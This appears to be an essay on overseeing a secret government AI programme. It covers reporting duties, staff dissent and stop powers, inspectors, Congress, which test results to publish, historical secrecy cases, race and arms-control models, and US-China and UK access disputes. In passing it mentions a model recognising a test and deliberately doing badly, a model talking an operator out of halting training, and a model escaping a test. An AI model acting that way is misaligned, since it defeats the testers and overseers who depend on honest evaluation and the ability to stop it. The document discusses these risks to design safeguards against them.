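Her plan first requires the technical teams to report to the project's leaders, its auditors and a separate group that estimates risk. The teams would report at regular intervals, such as quarterly, and whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list or effective compute had grown by a set factor. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in method. Under the safety rules she cites, OpenAI would test at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google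 DeepMind at every sixfold increase.

Such reports can detect abilities that somebody thought to list, but they can miss new kinds of danger, and they can fail if a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants an emergency line to the president, like the one American intelligence agencies set up for urgent warnings. The agencies' line cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to under one hour in its first year.

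People notice things that tests miss, such as a manager who ignores bad results. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes giving staff a formal way to dissent, modelled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A panel of three people, ideally from outside the dissenter's chain of command, would have to settle the dispute, not just record it. A representative could speak for the dissenter to keep them anonymous, and the dissenter could appeal. In a compartmentalised project, however, an engineer may see only a small part of the problem, and a colleague may easily guess who complained.

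The law also gives dissenters little protection. It is untested whether whistleblower laws cover these internal channels. Contractors' staff are protected when they report "a substantial and specific danger", but AI researchers often fear dangers that are neither certain nor specific. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

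She would also let any member of the technical staff briefly stop a training run, much as workers at Toyota can stop the production line. The person who carries out the order would have no contact with the model, so the model could not talk them out of it. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. A spy or saboteur could abuse this power, but a false alarm would delay training by hours, whereas failing to stop a dangerous run could cause irreversible harm.

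Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a board of civilian experts make the larger decisions. She contrasts it with the four physicists who gave the government non-binding advice on using the atomic bomb in 1945. Her board would need a supermajority to let a model pass each stage, from the start of training to wider access to other systems. Before each vote, engineers would have to present evidence that continuing was safe. She concedes that nobody can yet make a watertight safety case for very advanced models, so the project would probably have to pause. I think the design depends on whether leaders who fear China would accept a pause.

 

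Inspectors general, who audit government departments from within, can find missing records, broken rules and retaliation against staff. They usually can't tell whether a safety technique works, so Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general with technical staff. An agency may also continue a practice after its inspector general has criticised it. The CIA's inspector general criticised the agency's harsh interrogation programme in a secret report in 2004, but the agency kept using the methods for about three more years.

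Independent inspectors with clearances have a better record in nuclear safety. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees safety at the plants and laboratories that make American nuclear weapons. Its resident inspectors publish unclassified weekly reports on sites such as Los Alamos, and can describe a faulty ventilation system without revealing how a bomb works. The Energy Department must answer the board's recommendations but can reject them, and in 2018 it tried to restrict the board's access before Congress intervened. AI inspectors would have a harder job because AI researchers, unlike nuclear engineers, don't largely agree on what makes a system unsafe.

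### What Congress can find out

Congress can withhold money and demand documents, which no internal auditor can do, but it depends heavily on what agencies choose to tell it. For the most sensitive special access programmes, the defence secretary can waive the usual reporting requirements and inform only the chair and the senior minority member of each defence committee. Those few members often can't consult their own experts.

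A committee oversees a secret programme much better when its staff can read the original records. Staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee spent years reviewing more than six million pages on the CIA's interrogations. In 2014 the committee concluded that the agency had repeatedly given inaccurate information to Congress and the White House. The CIA disputed some of the findings. Its inspector general confirmed that agency employees had improperly searched computers the committee was using.

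Members of Congress who learn a secret may be unable to act on it. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden publicly asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not wittingly. Wyden knew about the agency's bulk collection of telephone records but could not say so, and the public found out that June from documents Edward Snowden leaked. A committee overseeing secret AI could likewise know that a model had failed its safety tests and be unable to tell voters.

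### Which test results would help attackers

Publishing everything would be a mistake, because an attacker could learn what to do from some results. The danger depends on how much detail a result contains.

| What the government publishes | What outsiders could check | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| The model's name and the date of the review | Whether a company took part | Almost nothing |
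| Whether it passed | Whether officials let a failing model through | A hint about which model to steal |
| The threshold for passing | Whether the standard is sensible, and whether officials have changed it | A target to stay just below |
| The test tasks | Whether the tests measure real dangers | Practice material, and sometimes a useful method |
| Full records of successful attacks | Whether the testers judged correctly | Working instructions |

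Full records of what an AI agent did during a test are the hardest case, because outside scientists could use them to check a test of hacking ability but criminals could use them to copy the attack. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that testers have to look at every step an agent took, because a correct final answer can hide a serious mistake.

Once a company has fixed a software flaw, testers can usually publish how a model exploited it. But a step that helps someone make a biological weapon may stay dangerous for decades, so testers should show it only to cleared scientists from outside the programme.

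Keeping test tasks secret also keeps the tests useful, since a company could train its model on published tasks and get a high score without making the model any safer. Schools keep examination papers secret for the same reason and release them after the examination. The government could likewise release retired tasks, which would let critics find bad questions while the current set stayed hidden.

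The White House could publish its framework and a list of the models it has reviewed, including whether each one passed, with little risk to security. Publishing the thresholds needs more care, because a developer might aim just below them, but officials could at least disclose any decision to loosen one.

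## How secrecy affects rivals and allies

Foreign governments read what a country publishes about its research and notice when it stops publishing. Secrecy can keep a rival from reacting to the research, but a rival that learns part of the secret may assume the worst about the rest.

### The missing papers

In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside cause. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union, he became a lieutenant in an air reconnaissance squadron. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he followed the foreign journals when he could and noticed that articles on uranium, which had appeared regularly before the war, had vanished. He concluded from their absence that other countries had made the work secret and were building an atomic bomb. American physicists had stopped publishing to keep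 useful facts from Germany, but by doing so they had alerted Flerov to their work.

Flerov wrote to Stalin, to his former supervisor Igor Kurchatov, and to Sergei Kaftanov, the official in charge of wartime science. He warned Stalin that once the West had a bomb there would be "no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the Soviet work. Stalin may never have seen the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. On 28 September 1942 Stalin ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume uranium research and report by the following April on whether a bomb was possible (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025, *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*). Kaftanov later recalled that Flerov's letters were one of the main reasons for the decision.

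The missing papers matter less in the fuller account that the historian David Holloway gives in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview*. A Soviet spy had sent Moscow the British report on the feasibility of a bomb by October 1941, but Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap, and the German army was approaching Moscow. Separate information about German work on a bomb later reached Stalin, and he signed an order that the physicist Abram Ioffe had drafted. Even then the project stayed small, with about 100 people in Kurchatov's laboratory in 1944. Stalin made the bomb an emergency programme only after Hiroshima.

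Flerov was right, but his letters probably had a modest effect. His case shows that an expert who already knows a field can learn something when publication suddenly stops. The frontier AI companies stopped publishing gradually, which gives outsiders less of a clue. The December 2026 warning about cryptography gave them a much bigger one, because foreign codebreakers now know that there is something to find. Defenders needed the warning, so it was probably worth issuing even though it revealed part of the secret.

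### The hidden programme that did not exist

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended American work on biological weapons, and the United States then destroyed its stocks. In 1972 the American, British and Soviet governments signed a treaty banning such weapons. The treaty had no provision for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which the government presented as a civilian drug developer.

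Ken Alibek, the deputy director of the Soviet biological weapons agency Biopreparat, who defected in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were also violating the ban on biological weapons. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found no biological weapons programme. By his account, his superiors still wanted a report saying there was one.

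American intelligence may have encouraged the belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and intelligence analyst, wrote in 2000 that the United States had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a continuing secret programme. If he was right, the deception may have helped Soviet planners justify building more weapons. There is no good public evidence of how seriously the Soviet leadership took the reports.

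The Soviet Union had other motives for developing biological weapons, at least as strong as the belief that the Americans were cheating. It had worked on such weapons since the 1920s. In the early 1970s the biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering would make new ones possible, and military money also helped to rebuild Soviet genetics, which Stalin's government had wrecked. The belief in American cheating probably made it easier for people to do what they already wanted to do. Nixon's public announcement did not remove that belief, though regular visits might have if the treaty had required them.

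Secrecy also hid what the programme did to Soviet citizens. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed tainted meat until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible.

### A model of a race

Soviet biologists and the Manhattan Project's scientists both acted on guesses about a rival they could not see. To study how such knowledge affects safety, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model of several teams racing to make the first powerful AI. It rests on these assumptions:

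- Each of *n* teams has a capability *x*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* measures enmity. At 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

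Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so skill matters more than recklessness when *μ* is large. Armstrong and his co-authors then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. The winner's safety level depends on what the teams know.

| What the teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) |
|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own capability | *μ* / (*en*) |
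| Only their own capability, *x* | *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1) |
| Everyone's capability | *Δ* / *e*, where *Δ* is the winner's lead in capability over the next team |

For two teams that are bitter enemies (*e* = 1), with *μ* = 2, the three safety levels become 1, *x*/2 and *Δ*, where *x* is a team's own capability and *Δ* is the gap between the two teams. Suppose the teams' capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2. If neither team knows either capability, both take full precautions and there is no risk. If each knows only its own, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25 per cent. If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger team chooses 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent.

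The last result arises because the weaker team knows that it will lose a careful race and regards losing as no better than a disaster. It therefore drops all its precautions and scores 1.2. The stronger team can spend only 0.3 on safety before its own score also falls to 1.2.

The same knowledge would help if the teams were far apart. With capabilities of 1.9 and 0.4, the leader could take every precaution, score 0.9 and still beat a reckless rival. To get the overall risk, one has to average over all the pairs that chance might produce. When each team knows only itself, the winner's capability *x* has probability density *x*/2 and its risk is 1 − *x*/2, so the average risk is

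∫₀² (1 − *x*/2)(*x*/2) d*x* = 1/3.

When both know everything, the lead *Δ* has density (2 − *Δ*)/2, and there is a risk only when the lead is less than 1, so the average is

∫₀¹ (1 − *Δ*)(2 − *Δ*)/2 d*Δ* = 5/12.

The paper's formulas give these results for two teams in other circumstances:

| Enmity and importance of skill | Teams know nothing | Teams know only themselves | Teams know everything |
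|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 1, *μ* = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model, but governments can't achieve it by classifying research, because the people running a project still know about it even when foreigners don't. The choice is therefore between the last two columns. Secrecy lowers the risk between bitter enemies when skill matters a good deal, but raises it in the bottom row, where the teams dislike each other less and cutting corners matters more.

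### When luck matters

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of its structure but added luck. With two states, the chance that one of them wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)),

where *d* is its lead in score and *m* is what they call decisiveness. With *m* = 20, a lead of 0.1 gives an 88 per cent chance of winning. With *m* = 2, the same lead gives only 55 per cent. As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears and the result is the same as in the older model.

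Secrecy about capabilities can be safer or more dangerous than openness, depending on how much luck matters. In a simulation with very hostile states, public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* was above about 6, and safer when it was below. A lower *m* means that luck matters more. As luck becomes more important, cutting corners improves a state's chances only slightly, so two states that know they are evenly matched soon become more careful. If capabilities are private, a weak state still takes risks because it suspects it is behind, and it adds precautions more slowly.

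On this account, states should show each other their progress early, when nobody knows which approach will work, and be more cautious about sharing it near the end. The Defense Science Board wanted a similar pattern in 1970 for different reasons. It is hard to say where AI stands now. Companies can predict fairly well how much additional computing power will improve their systems, which suggests a high *m*, but a surprising idea could still put a follower ahead.

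Emery-Xu and his co-authors illustrate the model with the Cold War missile race. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out long-range missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 such missiles and knew that the Soviet Union had four. Secrecy had allowed Khrushchev to bluff, which helped start an American build-up. But the build-up continued after the Americans learned the truth, reaching more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so mistaken fear explains only part of it.

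South Africa has been cited as an example of secrecy keeping the peace. It built six nuclear weapons without announcing them, and no regional race followed. This is weak evidence, because its neighbours could not have built a bomb anyway. The Manhattan Project is stronger evidence that a rival's secrecy can make things worse. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb, but Germany had in effect decided in 1942 not to build one. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

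Both models treat safety as something that only slows a team down. Neither includes the possibility that published safety research could make precautions easier for everyone, or that outside critics could find a flaw the team missed. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that secrecy can prevent rivals from building the trust they need for an agreement.

### Inspectors who learn too much

Rivals could escape a race by agreeing to limit it, if each could check that the other was complying. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that such agreements are rare mainly because an inspector who can see whether a state is cheating may also see how to attack it.

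Their model has two states, one of which might arm secretly while the other monitors it. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the first state keeps its promise if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in one period, *τ* is the chance that the monitor detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, *S* is the value the deal saves both sides, *G* is what the cheater would gain from its new weapon, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is what the cheater expects to lose when the deal collapses, and the right side is its temptation to cheat.

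Suppose, with invented figures, that *S* = 10, *G* = 50, *k* = 1 and *λ* = 0.1. The temptation is then 4, and a deal holds if the monitor catches at least a third of attempts to cheat. If cheating becomes twice as likely to succeed and all else stays the same, the temptation rises to 9 and the monitor has to catch 88 per cent. A technology that a state can develop quickly therefore needs much closer inspection.

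Closer inspection also lets the monitor learn more about the other state's defences. If inspection is close enough, the monitor would do better to break the deal and use what it has learned. A deal is possible only if the inspected state can safely allow enough inspection to deter cheating.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had used inspection teams to help people plotting against him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

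Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which were easy to see under construction. They could not agree to limit aircraft, because factories could switch from civilian to military models. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had.

In the 1980s American and Soviet negotiators found a way to verify a missile ban while revealing less about their other weapons. The ban covered a class of missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could easily lose track of. An early American proposal for inspections anywhere at any time alarmed both sides. A later one let inspectors into a single production site, where a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type but revealed nothing about the other missiles. The two governments signed the treaty in 1987.

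This last case also raises a doubt about the theory. By Coe and Vaynman's own account, Soviet leaders decided that their generals had been using secrecy to cover up incompetence. The generals' fears about security had been exaggerated, so the new leadership may have mattered as much as the new sensor. Hindsight is another problem, because a historian who knows whether a deal succeeded can easily describe the trade-off as mild or severe to match.

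The biological weapons treaty is especially hard to verify because laboratories are small, do ordinary medical work and hold commercial secrets. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for inspections, partly because it feared they would put its biodefence work and its companies' confidential information at risk.

AI shares features with both the battleships and the aircraft. Big data centres are visible to satellites and use electricity that is hard to hide, so states could check a limit on the number of them without sending inspectors inside. Checking a limit on what a company trains there would require inspectors near the chips, and perhaps near the weights, which a dishonest inspector could steal. Belfield's idea of having chips answer cryptographic challenges is the closest equivalent to the missile sensor.

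### A secret bid for dominance

A rival that can neither see into a programme nor negotiate limits on it might try to sabotage it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that a state close to dominating the world through AI should expect sabotage. Rivals would start by spying, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil training runs, and could eventually attack data centres or the power stations that supply them. The three called this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it could deter any state from seeking such dominance.

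One argument against a Manhattan Project for AI is that its supporters assume China would wait quietly while the United States built something that could overpower it. If Harris and Harris are right that nobody could hide such a project, China would know that it existed but not how far the work had progressed or what the Americans meant to do with it. A government that cannot see a rival's progress may attack too early out of fear.

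Sabotage is possible, and the data-centre attack that Harris and Harris were warned about would be cheap. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel later damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. But in both cases the attackers were stronger than their targets. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 but decided against it. An attack on American data centres would risk war with a nuclear power, so China might hesitate even if it was frightened.

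Deterrence of this sort also needs each side to notice when the other is close to winning. Rivals can fairly easily see large training runs, but not an algorithmic insight that makes training ten times cheaper. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted governments to explain in advance what they would treat as a threat, build data centres far from cities, and develop inspections that protect secrets. A government could do much of this while keeping its methods and weights classified, but it would have to disclose the programme's purpose and limits, which officials in a race are often reluctant to do.

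### Washington and Beijing

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios. In November President Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not explain what these would be (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The Chinese account said that AI should stay under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks includes this.

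Neither government could easily check a promise about military decisions. Inspectors would have to look inside the other side's command systems, an especially severe case of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. An incident channel requires much less disclosure, because one government can tell the other that a model has escaped from a test, and what it might attack, without revealing how anyone built it. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to notify each other of nuclear accidents that could be mistaken for an attack.

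Secrecy could still make the channel useless. An engineer who notices an accident in a classified programme may not be allowed to tell the officials who run the channel, and those officials may need permission to tell China. The officials would have to decide in advance which facts to release, since a runaway model could spread before they got approval. Officials may also lie, as Soviet officials did for 13 years about the deaths in Sverdlovsk. The channel is more likely to work for accidents that the other side would discover anyway.

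### Britain waits its turn

Keeping research secret from rivals usually also means keeping it from some allies. In September 2026 the Greek news site Enikos, summarising a Politico story, reported that the White House, through its Office of the National Cyber Director, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the American government had tested them. A senior official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before its partners received the models.

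Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, saying that only a group of American organisations had access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but said that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The institute regained access within weeks.

The official's reason is sensible for a delay of a few days or weeks, because a model that finds software flaws gives whoever holds it a head start, but it becomes weaker as the delay grows. The American testing centre has a few dozen technical staff and much less money than the British one, so Washington was making the larger tester wait for the smaller one. British testers might also find a danger that the Americans have missed, and American companies could then fix it before release.

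The British episode followed a much blunter one on 12 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended the models for all customers because it could not easily separate foreign nationals from other users, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by RUSI, a British defence think tank. RUSI warned that such orders would push allies to build their own models or adopt Chinese ones. It cited a British industrial group planning a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and Singapore's national programme, which builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

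Those projects don't prove that the order drove anyone away, since governments had other reasons to want their own AI and some of the plans predated it. Atomic weapons are a stronger precedent. In 1946 Congress cut off Britain, which had helped to build the bomb, from American nuclear secrets. Britain spent some of the following years rediscovering them and tested its own bomb in 1952. The two countries resumed sharing in 1958.

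RUSI did not object to governments testing models before release. The European Union can also demand access, under a published law. The American order of June 2026 set its threshold in secret, so an ally that loses access cannot tell whether the cause is a security rule or a political dispute. Washington could tell allied testers the threshold and a date by which they will receive each model, without disclosing either to China.
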